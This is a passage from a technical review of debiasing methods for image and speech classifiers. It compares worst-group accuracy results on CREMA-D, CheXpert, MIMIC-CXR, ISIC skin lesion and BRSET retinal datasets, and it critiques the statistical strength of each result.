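| Learning from Failure | 25.0% | 44.3% | 63.3% | 76.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.9% | 48.5% | 64.7% | 80.0% |
| Group DRO with DIM's graded groups | 27.2% | 49.8% | 69.4% | 82.5% |
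| Extra images chosen with DIM | 35.6% | 54.7% | 72.5% | 89.7% |

On CIFAR-100, reweighting with DIM's groups gives almost the same worst-subgroup accuracy as Just Train Twice. DIM's advantage is larger on Breeds, which has higher-quality photographs in 13 broad classes. Adding new images of the weak subgroups helps much more on CIFAR-100, but most of this improvement doesn't depend on DIM. Extra images chosen by an earlier method, which finds only one direction per class, gave a worst-subgroup accuracy of 33.7%.

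These experiments are only indirectly about bias. Beavers belong to the class of aquatic mammals, and a network can do badly on them because they are hard to recognise or look like something else. Finding such a subgroup helps in deciding what data to collect, but it doesn't show that the network relies on a misleading cue.

### One speech model under five definitions of the groups

Li and colleagues, who developed CHORD, tested whether a single correction could help with several attributes at once. They used CREMA-D, which contains 7,442 recordings of 91 actors expressing six emotions. They debiased one model without labels for any attribute of the speaker, then measured its worst-group accuracy under five definitions of the groups. For Group DRO, they trained five models, each with the labels for one definition. The last column shows each of those models' result on the definition it was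 trained for.

| Groups defined by emotion and | ERM | CHORD | Group DRO, matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 62.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Race, in two categories | 61.5% | 69.6% | 57.9% |
| Age, in two bands | 62.5% | 69.4% | 64.2% |
| Age, in four bands | 52.6% | 64.5% | 57.9% |
| Sex and race together | 59.5% | 64.9% | 56.7% |
| Mean | 59.6% | 67.0% | 59.2% |

CHORD improved on ERM under every definition, and average accuracy stayed at 77.1%, whereas most methods here lose some average accuracy. In contrast, Learning from Failure improved results for one group of the two-coloured digits but worsened them for another.

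The comparison with Group DRO is weak evidence about the value of bias labels. Li and colleagues ran Group DRO with one random seed per attribute and no tuning, which they acknowledge might improve it. Group DRO did worse than ERM on three of the five definitions, even though it had the matching labels. Poor settings are a likely cause, since Sagawa and colleagues had found that Group DRO needs strong regularisation or early stopping. CHORD also fits its correction to the validation recordings.

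The five results aren't independent either. Two of the definitions divide the same ages differently, and another combines sex with race, so a gain on one will often produce a gain on another. Some groups are also small. Four age bands and six emotions make 24 groups, and even if the whole collection were split evenly among them, each would have only about 310 recordings. At 60% accuracy, the margin of error for a group that size would be more than five points, and it would be larger for the test groups, which have fewer recordings. The ten runs behind each CHORD score don't reduce this uncertainty, because they all use the same test recordings.

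Li and colleagues don't claim that CHORD identified or removed a separate bias for each attribute. It may have corrected one weakness that affected several kinds of speaker. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities on UrbanCars, where the two cues are known and independent, but it isn't among the seven benchmarks in the CHORD paper.

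## Chest radiographs within and across hospitals

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) measured how much chest drains can inflate the measured performance of a classifier for pneumothorax (collapsed lung). A radiologist marked the drains in test images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found drains in about 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

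A network can also use the hospital as a cue. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, used 158,323 X-rays from three US institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Networks could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly, and ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would give an AUC of 0.861 on the new images from those sources.

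*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) studied an extreme case, a widely used dataset in which nearly all the COVID-positive images came from one source and the negative images came from other hospitals and earlier years. Networks trained on it learned to use the letters that mark left and right, other annotations and the borders of the images. Their AUC fell from above 0.99 on images from the training sources to about 0.7 on images from other sources.

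### CHORD on CheXpert

CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays from Stanford, is the main test of label-free debiasing on radiographs. Li and colleagues used it to evaluate CHORD, which retrains a network's last layer on examples chosen with the help of several encoders. They took the task and groups from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. The classifier decides whether an X-ray should be labeled "No Finding", meaning that the patient has no illness. Combining the two classes with two sexes and three categories of race (White, Black and Other) gives 12 groups.

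| Method | Labels for race and sex | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 89.8% | 31.2% |
| NSF | None | 81.9% | 70.2% |
| CHORD | None | 81.6% | 71.4% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 78.9% | 74.5% |

CHORD more than doubles worst-group accuracy. It comes within about three points of Group DRO and beats NSF, its simpler predecessor, by only 1.2 points. Both differences may be due to chance. The smallest group has 506 training images and, if the test set has the same mix, about 100 test images. With 100 test images, the margin of error at 71% accuracy is nearly nine points.

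The training, validation and test images all come from Stanford, so this experiment can't show what would happen at another hospital.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to performance here, because only about a tenth of CheXpert's X-rays have the label "No Finding". A program that never gave this label would be right about 90% of the time, slightly more often than ERM.

The figures in the table also limit how many errors of each kind a model can make. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays are normal. ERM makes 1,022 errors, so it labels at most 1,022 abnormal X-rays "No Finding". CHORD makes 1,838 errors. Its accuracy is at least 71.4% in every group, so at most 286 of these errors are on normal X-rays, and it labels at least 1,552 abnormal X-rays "No Finding". For Group DRO, the number is at least 1,855.

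Both methods therefore raise worst-group accuracy while misclassifying more ill patients as healthy. Someone using the classifier to decide which X-rays a radiologist can skip might prefer ERM, despite its worst-group accuracy of 31.2%. A hospital would have to weigh the two kinds of error before treating the gain as an improvement.

### How much class balancing explains

Yang and colleagues describe CheXpert as having rare classes and rare attribute values. They mark Waterbirds, but not CheXpert, as having a spurious correlation. A method could therefore do well on CheXpert without removing any misleading cue.

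Their results make this explanation likely. The table below gives worst-group accuracies for CheXpert and for MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The task and the kinds of groups are the same for both. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on each collection, so the accuracies don't measure transfer between hospitals.

| Method | Labels for race and sex | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
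| ERM | None | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| Learning from Failure | None | 13.7% | 62.2% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| Last layer retrained with balanced classes | None | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Group DRO, with the classes as groups | None | 74.7% | 67.4% |
| Group DRO, with the full groups | Training and validation | 74.5% | 74.4% |

On CheXpert, retraining the last layer with balanced classes gives 74.6%, about three points more than CHORD. This retraining uses no labels for race or sex, no outside encoders and no search for bias-conflicting examples. Group DRO does as well with class labels alone as it does when labels for race and sex are added.

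The scores for CHORD and class balancing come from two different papers, whose ERM baselines differ by more than ten points. However, Li and colleagues used the same preprocessing and groups as Yang and colleagues, and their Group DRO score is identical to the one in this table. CHORD also balances the classes to some extent, because it gives each class equal total weight among the surviving outliers. The CHORD paper doesn't compare the method with class balancing alone, either here or on Waterbirds.

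On MIMIC-CXR, by contrast, Yang and colleagues don't list class imbalance as a problem, and class balancing doesn't help. Group DRO gains about six points over ERM when it has labels for race and sex, but no method in the table improves on ERM without those labels. MIMIC-CXR would therefore be a harder test for CHORD than CheXpert, but it isn't among the benchmarks in the CHORD paper.

Class balancing may work on CheXpert mostly by changing the threshold for "No Finding". When one class is nine times as common as the other, giving them equal weight multiplies the predicted odds of the rare class by nine. An X-ray that the network previously gave a 10% chance of being normal, or odds of 1 to 9, now gets even odds. The network can then classify many more X-rays as normal without being any better at distinguishing normal X-rays from abnormal ones.

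Model selection is also unusually important on this dataset. When Yang and colleagues stopped training at the highest overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 30.9 points lower than at the best possible stopping time. When they stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy, it was only 0.4 points lower.

They also built a dataset, CXRMultisite, by combining X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert so that the hospital is correlated with the class. ERM and Learning from Failure both had a worst-group accuracy of 50.1%, and Just Train Twice reached 57.9%. Retraining the last layer gave 61.8% with balanced classes and 65.2% with balanced groups. This dataset is closer to the problem Zech and colleagues found, but it still isn't an external test because both hospitals supplied training images.

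### Reversing a known cue

A stronger test of reliance on a cue reverses the cue's relation to the disease. Müller and Berens (2026) did this with CheXpert in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the cue was the patient's sex. They chose training images so that sex indicated the right answer 95% of the time. They cite the COVID-19 dataset as evidence that correlations this strong can occur in practice.

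Most of the methods they compared split the network's features into two parts, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for sex. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the average loss on the two prediction tasks, $D$ measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. One choice of $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only when the two parts are independent. Another is mutual information, which a second network has to estimate. An adversarial method instead trains the features so that a classifier can't predict sex from them. All these methods need to know each training patient's sex, as does the simpler remedy of repeating images from the rare combinations of sex and disease.

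The first two columns of results below are AUCs for detecting effusion. The "reversed" test images are again from CheXpert, but 95% of them have the combinations of sex and disease that were rare in training. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the features intended for effusion; the ideal is 50%.

| Method | Usual test images | Reversed test images | Sex identified |
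|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

The ERM model has an AUC below 0.5 on the reversed images, so it tends to rank healthy patients above ill ones. Rebalancing raises the AUC to 0.84. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a different threshold can't explain this gain. The model must have learned to use its features differently.

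Rebalancing does about as well as the best disentanglement methods, although its features still contain a good deal of information about sex. Good performance on this test therefore doesn't require removing all information about a cue, but removing it might matter to someone who later trains a new classifier on the same features. Of the methods in the table, mutual information leaves the least information about sex in the features, but training took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for rebalancing with distance correlation and 2 for rebalancing alone.

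The reversed images simulate a new environment in which only one known cue has changed. Real hospitals also differ in their machines, patients and ways of labelling images. Müller and Berens repeat a warning from DeGrave and colleagues that a network may switch to another shortcut.

### What changes at a new hospital

A classifier can perform worse at a new hospital without relying on a misleading cue. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two ordinary networks on NIH images and tested them on 720 X-rays from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. They used no debiasing method, so their results are a baseline for debiasing methods.

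The networks' ability to rank patients transferred fairly well. For the eight findings labelled at both sites, a convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. For the ten findings that could be evaluated in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think that better labels may explain the rise, since five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. The comparison between NIH and Hanoi therefore involves a change in labelling method as well as a change of hospital.

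The thresholds transferred much less well. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected 0.8% of cases of edema, or fluid in the lungs, compared with 42.4% at NIH. For an enlarged heart, the rate fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. The AUC for both findings was still above 0.82, so the network mostly ranked patients with the finding above those without it, but gave too few of them a score above the threshold. For a few findings, sensitivity rose instead. The second network, a vision transformer, detected 70.0% of cases of partial lung collapse at Stanford, up from 49.5% at NIH.

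Worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold, so a debiasing method can raise it at one hospital by choosing a threshold that suits the mix of patients there. The same threshold may be wrong at the next hospital. Choosing a new one requires some labelled images from that hospital, but not necessarily a new network. An external test should report both the AUC and the accuracy at the original threshold, because accuracy can collapse while the AUC hardly changes.

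Chapagai and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. A doctor might hope to catch a shortcut by noticing that the highlighted area lies outside the chest. The team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence. The addition never improved the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. When its maps concentrated on the chest, the convolutional network made slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at NIH made the detector worse in Hanoi.

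The convolutional network's confidence was more useful than its saliency maps for filtering out false alarms. Keeping only the half of its positive findings in Hanoi that were furthest above the threshold reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half whose saliency maps concentrated most on the chest reduced it only to 50.3%. Saliency maps may still help people discover a suspicious cue, but a map's concentration on the chest is weak evidence that a particular answer is right.

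### Fairness at home and elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied transfer on a larger scale in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). They used six chest X-ray datasets from several countries, as well as skin and eye images. For the main radiology experiments, they trained more than 3,000 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on the other five datasets. The tasks included pneumothorax and "No Finding". They measured fairness as the difference in error rates between groups defined by age, sex or race.

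Besides ERM, the study tested resampling, Group DRO, two adversarial methods that remove information about the group, and averaging a network's weights over the course of training. Resampling, Group DRO and the adversarial methods used labels for the patients' attributes. Weight averaging didn't, but it isn't designed to find or remove a bias. The study is therefore mainly evidence about supervised debiasing.

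On new images from MIMIC-CXR, debiasing could reduce the gaps between groups with little loss of overall performance. However, the models that were fairest on MIMIC-CXR were often not the fairest on the other datasets. Overall AUC was more predictable, since models that ranked patients well on MIMIC-CXR generally did so on the other datasets too.

Models whose features contained the least information about patients' attributes tended to stay fairer at new hospitals. Choosing a model by this criterion gave better results than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. But measuring how well the features predict age, sex or race requires labels for those attributes, so the finding offers little help to a hospital that lacks them.

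It also gives a reason to doubt that a good worst-group score on CheXpert would carry over to other hospitals. The supervised methods were given labels for the groups they were meant to protect, and their advantage still often failed to transfer. A label-free method has to infer the groups from one hospital's data, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better.

### Debiasing tested at a second hospital

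In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested debiased networks on radiographs from another hospital. They trained the networks to detect pneumothorax on 2,914 CheXpert images, half with the condition and half with no finding, then tested them on 1,000 MIMIC images. To introduce bias, they added one of three marks to the training images: faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place.

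Their method first trains a "teacher" network on a fifth of the images, which they select to be free of the mark. A "student" network then learns from the remaining, biased images and also tries to match the teacher's predictions. Small classifiers attached to the inner layers of each network make a prediction at each depth. The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\sum_i \alpha_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)$$

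where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the student's and teacher's predicted class probabilities at layer $i$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that layer. Matching the inner layers matters. When Boland and colleagues matched only the final predictions, the AUC on CheXpert images with the fixed square was 0.640, compared with 0.747 when they also matched five inner layers.

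The student needs no bias labels, but someone must know the cue and find images without it for the teacher. Small mistakes in choosing these images can matter. The student's performance began to suffer when 5% of the teacher's pneumothorax images contained the noise or the fixed square, but it held up even at 15% with the randomly placed square.

In the external test, every pneumothorax image in the student's training set had the mark and no normal image did. The table gives AUCs on CheXpert and MIMIC images without any added mark. CutOut and CutMix don't use bias labels. CutOut hides random parts of each training image, and CutMix replaces random parts with patches from other images.

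| Training | Noise: CheXpert / MIMIC | Fixed square: CheXpert / MIMIC | Random square: CheXpert / MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on images without marks | 0.754 / 0.737 | 0.754 / 0.737 | 0.754 / 0.737 |
| ERM | 0.491 / 0.461 | 0.599 / 0.548 | 0.704 / 0.688 |
| CutOut | 0.527 / 0.424 | 0.604 / 0.571 | 0.741 / 0.730 |
| CutMix | 0.608 / 0.526 | 0.743 / 0.692 | 0.776 / 0.724 |
| Distillation from the teacher | 0.741 / 0.733 | 0.749 / 0.759 | 0.763 / 0.763 |

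Distillation does about as well at the second hospital as ordinary training on images without marks. For the random square, CutMix has the highest AUC at the first hospital, but distillation beats it on MIMIC. The comparison favours distillation somewhat, because only distillation learned from a set of images chosen to be free of the mark. All the methods also benefited from a validation set in which the mark was equally common in both classes.

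Boland and colleagues left Just Train Twice and Group DRO out of this test, because neither can work when the cue and the class coincide in every training example. Let $f_{\text{cue}}$ be a classifier that answers "pneumothorax" whenever it sees the mark. It makes no mistakes in training, so

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[f_{\text{cue}}(x_i)\ne y_i]=0$$

for any weights $w_i$. If the first model in Just Train Twice learns this rule, its error set is empty. If it makes a few mistakes for other reasons, repeating those images still leaves the mark in every pneumothorax image and in no normal one. Group DRO has the same problem even though it knows which images have the mark. Two of its four groups, pneumothorax without the mark and normal lungs with it, contain no images, so it has no loss to minimise for them.

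The other methods avoid this problem by creating or adding the missing examples. CutOut sometimes covers the square, which leaves a pneumothorax image with no visible mark. It can't cover noise that fills the whole image, which probably explains why it does so poorly on those images. The teacher learns from real pneumothorax images without the mark.

Boland and colleagues tested Just Train Twice on CheXpert with weaker correlations. They measured how much more often a network detected pneumothorax when the mark pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to the wrong one. When the fixed square's correlation was lowered from 95% to 75%, this difference fell from 91 to 39 percentage points for ERM, from 95 to 26 for Just Train Twice and from 98 to 33 for Group DRO, while it rose from 9 to 13 for distillation. They used recommended settings without tuning them for these images, so tuning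 might have helped Just Train Twice and Group DRO.

None of these studies tests a method that infers the bias, such as Just Train Twice or CHORD, on radiographs from a hospital that supplied no training or validation data. CutOut and CutMix, which also need no bias labels, were tested this way, but they alter images at random without inferring the bias. The evidence for CHORD on radiographs is the CheXpert result, where simple class balancing does at least as well.

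Even the test on MIMIC does not resolve the original problem of chest drains, because Boland and colleagues controlled only the marks they had added. Drains could still appear more often in the teacher's images of patients with pneumothorax, and the student could then learn that cue from the teacher. If drains also accompany pneumothorax in the MIMIC images, a network that relied on them would score well at both hospitals. To detect this, researchers would have to test the network separately on patients who had not yet received a drain, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did.

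## Skin and eye images with misleading marks or a new camera

Dermatologists photograph suspicious moles through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope, and the pictures often include objects as well as skin. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that clinicians put a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so rulers accompany malignant lesions for reasons unrelated to how the lesions look. Bandages and coloured patches appear mostly beside benign ones. The images in this research come mainly from a large public archive, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC).

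### Bandages on skin lesions

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues, 2023) used ISIC images in which only benign lesions had bandages. The researchers digitally added bandages to some images of malignant lesions to create a rare group. The training set contained 4,843 benign images without a bandage and 4,890 with one, and 5,205 malignant images without a bandage and 1,000 with one.

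The table gives test accuracies. The average weights the four groups equally.

| Method | Bandage labels in training | Average | Malignant with bandage | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 79.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Fixed group weights | Yes | 79.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 84.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 84.6% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
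| Group DRO, adjusted for group size | Yes | 86.6% | 80.3% | 78.6% |
| DFR | Last layer only | 87.1% | 86.5% | 75.8% |
| Group DRO with adversarial training, then a new last layer | Yes | 86.3% | 81.3% | 80.0% |

Just Train Twice did no better than ERM, and Correct-N-Contrast, the other method without bandage labels, did worse. Both rely on the mistakes of a first model. When Kumar and colleagues examined those mistakes, only 1.05% to 2.75% were malignant lesions with a bandage. By the published counts, such lesions make up 6% of the training set, so giving the mistakes extra weight would reduce the lesions' share of what the second model learns from.

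The first model probably made other mistakes because most images lack the cue. Kuang and colleagues found that an auxiliary model in this situation learns the intended feature as well as the cue. Nearly two-thirds of the images have no bandage, and these are split almost evenly between benign and malignant, so the mistakes will include many lesions that are hard to diagnose.

Group DRO used the labels but also didn't work as expected. The network soon fitted the rare group's training images, so their loss fell and Group DRO gave more weight to the two groups without bandages. The adjusted version adds a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss when it sets the weights, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. This keeps the weight on a small group high even after the network has fitted it. With this adjustment, accuracy on malignant lesions with a bandage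 rose by four points.

DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced images, did best on malignant lesions with bandages, the group that the bias harms, but a different group then became the worst, at 75.8%. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a drawback of the method. The loss seems to have been small, because the published averages imply that the two groups without bandages together averaged about 83% under ERM and 81% under DFR. The new worst group may therefore have been weak all along and become the worst mainly because DFR lifted the other one above it. The combination of Group DRO, adversarial training and a new last layer had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR, so the choice between them depends on whether one tracks the worst group or only malignant lesions with bandages.

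This experiment is partly artificial because the bandages on benign lesions were real and those on malignant lesions were pasted in. A network could in principle learn to tell the two kinds apart. Kumar and colleagues also used a dataset with a natural bias, Fitzpatrick 17k, which classifies skin from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest). Malignant conditions make up 15.4% of its type 1 images and 9.6% of its type 6 images. The ERM model's AUC for detecting malignant conditions was 0.88 on types 1 and 2 but 0.81 on types 5 and 6.

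Just Train Twice and Correct-N-Contrast again underperformed, and DFR left the AUC for malignant conditions on dark skin at 0.81. Group DRO with the size adjustment raised it to 0.88, but lowered the AUC for recognising non-neoplastic conditions (those that aren't growths) on dark skin from 0.86 to 0.79, and the average over all groups from 0.81 to 0.78. Of the 18 groups, ERM did worst on benign lesions on type 6 skin, a group the bias wasn't expected to harm.

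### Reversing seven artifacts at once

Real skin images can contain several such cues. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, marked seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Each had only a modest correlation with malignancy. Yet earlier work had found that a network could reach an AUC of 0.71 when a black box covered the lesion and at least 70% of the image, compared with 0.86 on whole images. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that networks may either combine many weak cues or rely mainly on cues people can't see, such as slight differences between cameras.

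They built a harder test by dividing the ISIC images so that the artifacts' correlations with malignancy were stronger in training and reversed in the test set. They call this a *trap set*. They then tried a method called Learning Not to Learn, which adds a small classifier for each artifact to the network. The classifiers learn to detect the artifacts, while the feature extractor learns to diagnose lesions and to make detection harder. In effect, the extractor minimises

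$$L_{\text{lesion}}-0.3\sum_{k=1}^{7}L_k$$

where $L_{\text{lesion}}$ is the diagnostic loss and $L_k$ is the loss of the classifier for artifact $k$. The method needs all seven artifact labels for every training image, so it is supervised debiasing. A second approach replaced everything outside the lesion with the corresponding part of an average training image. It needs an outline of each lesion but no artifact labels.

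The results below are all AUCs for ResNet-18 networks. The last two columns use the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a separate collection for teaching dermatologists.

| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermatoscope images | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Replacing the background gave the best result on the trap test and the worst on the Atlas's dermatoscope images, where it scored five points below Learning Not to Learn. That gap is well outside the reported spreads of about one point. Poor lesion outlines may explain part of it, since the Atlas came without outlines and software had to draw them. Replacing the background also removes surrounding skin that can help with the diagnosis, and using that skin does little to improve a score on a trap test.

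Bissoto and colleagues concluded that debiasing methods weren't ready for this problem. On ordinary photographs, debiasing raised AUC by 0.024 when both networks used ResNet-18. The larger improvement they highlight, from 0.634 without debiasing to a best of 0.701 with it, compares networks with different architectures.

### Later skin-lesion results

Results improved two years later, but only with more information. In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) moved to the larger ISIC 2019 collection and used classifiers trained on the hand-marked images to predict which artifacts were present. They treated each combination of artifacts and diagnosis as a group, giving more than 90 groups, and trained with Group DRO. They chose its settings using validation images with the same biases as the training images.

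On the hardest trap test, ERM had an AUC of 0.58 and Group DRO 0.68. Representation Self-Challenging, which needs no artifact labels and switches off the most predictive features at each training step so that the network has to learn others, reached only 0.59. When the researchers also replaced the skin around each test lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the picture, Group DRO rose to 0.74. The same image changes raised ERM above 0.72 without any change to its training, so most of the gain came from knowing where the lesion was. ERM's improvement also suggests that its network had learned useful features of lesions, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for birds.

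The methods' ranking changed again on four outside collections. The combination with the best trap score consistently beat the other methods on only one, PAD-UFES-20, and did worse on the other three. Group DRO without the noise helped on one collection at every level of training bias and on another when that bias was strong, but it didn't help on the Atlas's dermatoscope images. The two collections where results improved most contained artifacts that were also in the training images, dark corners in one and ink in the other. Bissoto and colleagues infer that the models had learned to ignore artifacts found in the training images rather than to rely on clinically relevant features.

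A third study, *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023), adds the extra information at diagnosis, when a person marks points on the lesion and on any artifacts. The method then keeps the 10% of features that respond most to the lesion relative to the artifacts and switches off the rest. With 20 points of each kind, the AUC on the hardest trap test rose from 0.584 to 0.750. With one point on the lesion and one on the background, it rose to 0.682. T3A and Tent, which adapt to the test images without a person's help, scored 0.567 and 0.541.

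Tools for finding the artifacts have since become less dependent on labels. *S²COPE* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe visual features in ISIC images, and its descriptions included "green circular patch" without the model being given any artifact names. The system still used patch labels to decide which images to filter out. Pasting a patch onto a malignant lesion that the classifier had diagnosed correctly caused an error in 74.9% of cases before filtering and 59.9% after retraining on the filtered data. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), Wegley, Hoog and colleagues outlined hair, dark corners, ink and rulers in ISIC 2019 images, which should make it easier to test label-free methods on several real artifacts.

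### How CAPRA estimates hidden groups

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes objects with a definite place in an image, such as bandages and rulers, from the slight changes in colour or brightness that a different scanner produces across the whole picture. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CAPRA for cases where the records that would reveal such differences are missing. CAPRA tries to recover information about the patient and the image from the image itself.

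The main experiment uses BRSET, a Brazilian collection of photographs of the retina. The task is to assign each photograph to one of three grades of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. CAPRA works in the following steps:

1. For each attribute, such as age or focus, a "teacher" network predicts a value from the image.
2. CAPRA turns these predictions into short tags, for example for an age of 55 to 64. A classifier learns to grade retinopathy from the image and its tags.
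3. A small set of images with known attributes shows how often each teacher is right, and CAPRA corrects the teachers' probabilities accordingly.
4. It gives each attribute a weight that is high when the teacher is reliable and the classifier's performance differs greatly between values of the attribute.
5. It freezes the parts of the classifier that read the image and the tags, and retrains the rest with more weight on images that probably belong to high-risk groups.

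The corrected probability in step 3 that image $i$ has value $v$ of attribute $k$ is

$$q^{(k)}_{i,v}=(1-\lambda_k)\,p^{(k)}_{i,v}+\lambda_k\,C_{k,\hat v_i,v}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability after a standard adjustment for overconfidence, $\hat v_i$ is the value it considers most likely, and $C$ is the share of calibration images with that prediction whose true value is $v$. Suppose a teacher is 90% sure that a photograph is out of focus, but only 60% of the photographs it describes this way really are. With $\lambda_k=0.5$, the corrected probability is 75%. Because this is still quite uncertain, CAPRA reduces the influence of focus on that image's weight in step 5.

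In step 5, the image's weight, before capping and rescaling, is

$$\hat w_i=1+\lambda\sum_k \alpha_k\,r^{(k)}_i\,e^{(k)}_i$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the attribute's weight from step 4, $r^{(k)}_i$ is close to 1 when the corrected probabilities are concentrated and 0 when they are evenly spread, and $e^{(k)}_i$ measures the excess risk of the groups the image probably belongs to. On BRSET, the image-quality attribute had the most reliable predictions, but age got the most weight because it was more closely related to the classifier's failures.

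CAPRA isn't fully label-free by the definition used for the earlier methods, because its calibration set must have attribute records. Someone must therefore have decided which attributes to record. CAPRA doesn't need these records for most of the training images or for the patients it later diagnoses. It uses the calibration labels a second time to choose the final model. Among the versions whose score on ordinary validation images is within one standard error of the best, it picks the one that does best on its worst group in the calibration set.

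### From clinic cameras to handheld ones

Li, Li and colleagues compared two variants of CAPRA on BRSET and on mBRSET, a collection of retinal photographs from handheld cameras. They used mBRSET only for the final test.

*Balanced accuracy* is the share of each class that a model classifies correctly, averaged over the classes. *Macro-F1* also gives every class equal weight but counts false alarms too. For a class $c$ with $TP_c$ correct detections, $FP_c$ false alarms and $FN_c$ missed cases, among $K$ classes, the two measures are

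$$\mathrm{BA}=\frac1K\sum_{c}\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c},\qquad \text{macro-}F_1=\frac1K\sum_{c}\frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}$$

If a model finds 40 of 50 severe cases but raises 120 false alarms, that class enters the balanced accuracy average as 80% (its recall) but the macro-F1 average as only 38% (its F1 score). The third measure, worst-group accuracy, here excludes groups with too few images.

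| Variant | BRSET, balanced accuracy | BRSET, worst group | mBRSET, balanced accuracy | mBRSET, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 81.6 ± 1.6% | 72.9 ± 2.2% | 66.8 ± 3.1% | 52.6 ± 3.7% |
| Full | 80.2 ± 2.0% | 71.1 ± 2.5% | 69.1 ± 2.7% | 60.8 ± 4.2% |

In balanced accuracy, the only measure reported for both collections, the simpler variant leads the full one by 1.4 points on BRSET and trails it by 2.3 on the handheld images of mBRSET. Both differences are within the reported spreads, which the paper doesn't define. If the spreads are standard errors and the two results are independent, the difference on mBRSET has a standard error of 4.1 points, and even the 8.2-point gain in macro-F1, with a standard error of 5.6, could be due to chance. If they are standard deviations over several training runs, the macro-F1 gain is more convincing, but the reversal in balanced accuracy remains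 doubtful.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. The paper calls the simpler variant the "CAPRA anchor" but doesn't define it. The discussion suggests that the anchor lacks the calibration and the extra weighting, but doesn't explain how the anchor's final version was selected. If only the full variant used the calibration set for selection, part of its advantage could come from that.

The comparison doesn't include ERM, so we can't tell whether either variant transfers better than an ordinary network. Without that baseline, the drop of more than ten points in balanced accuracy for both variants is hard to interpret.

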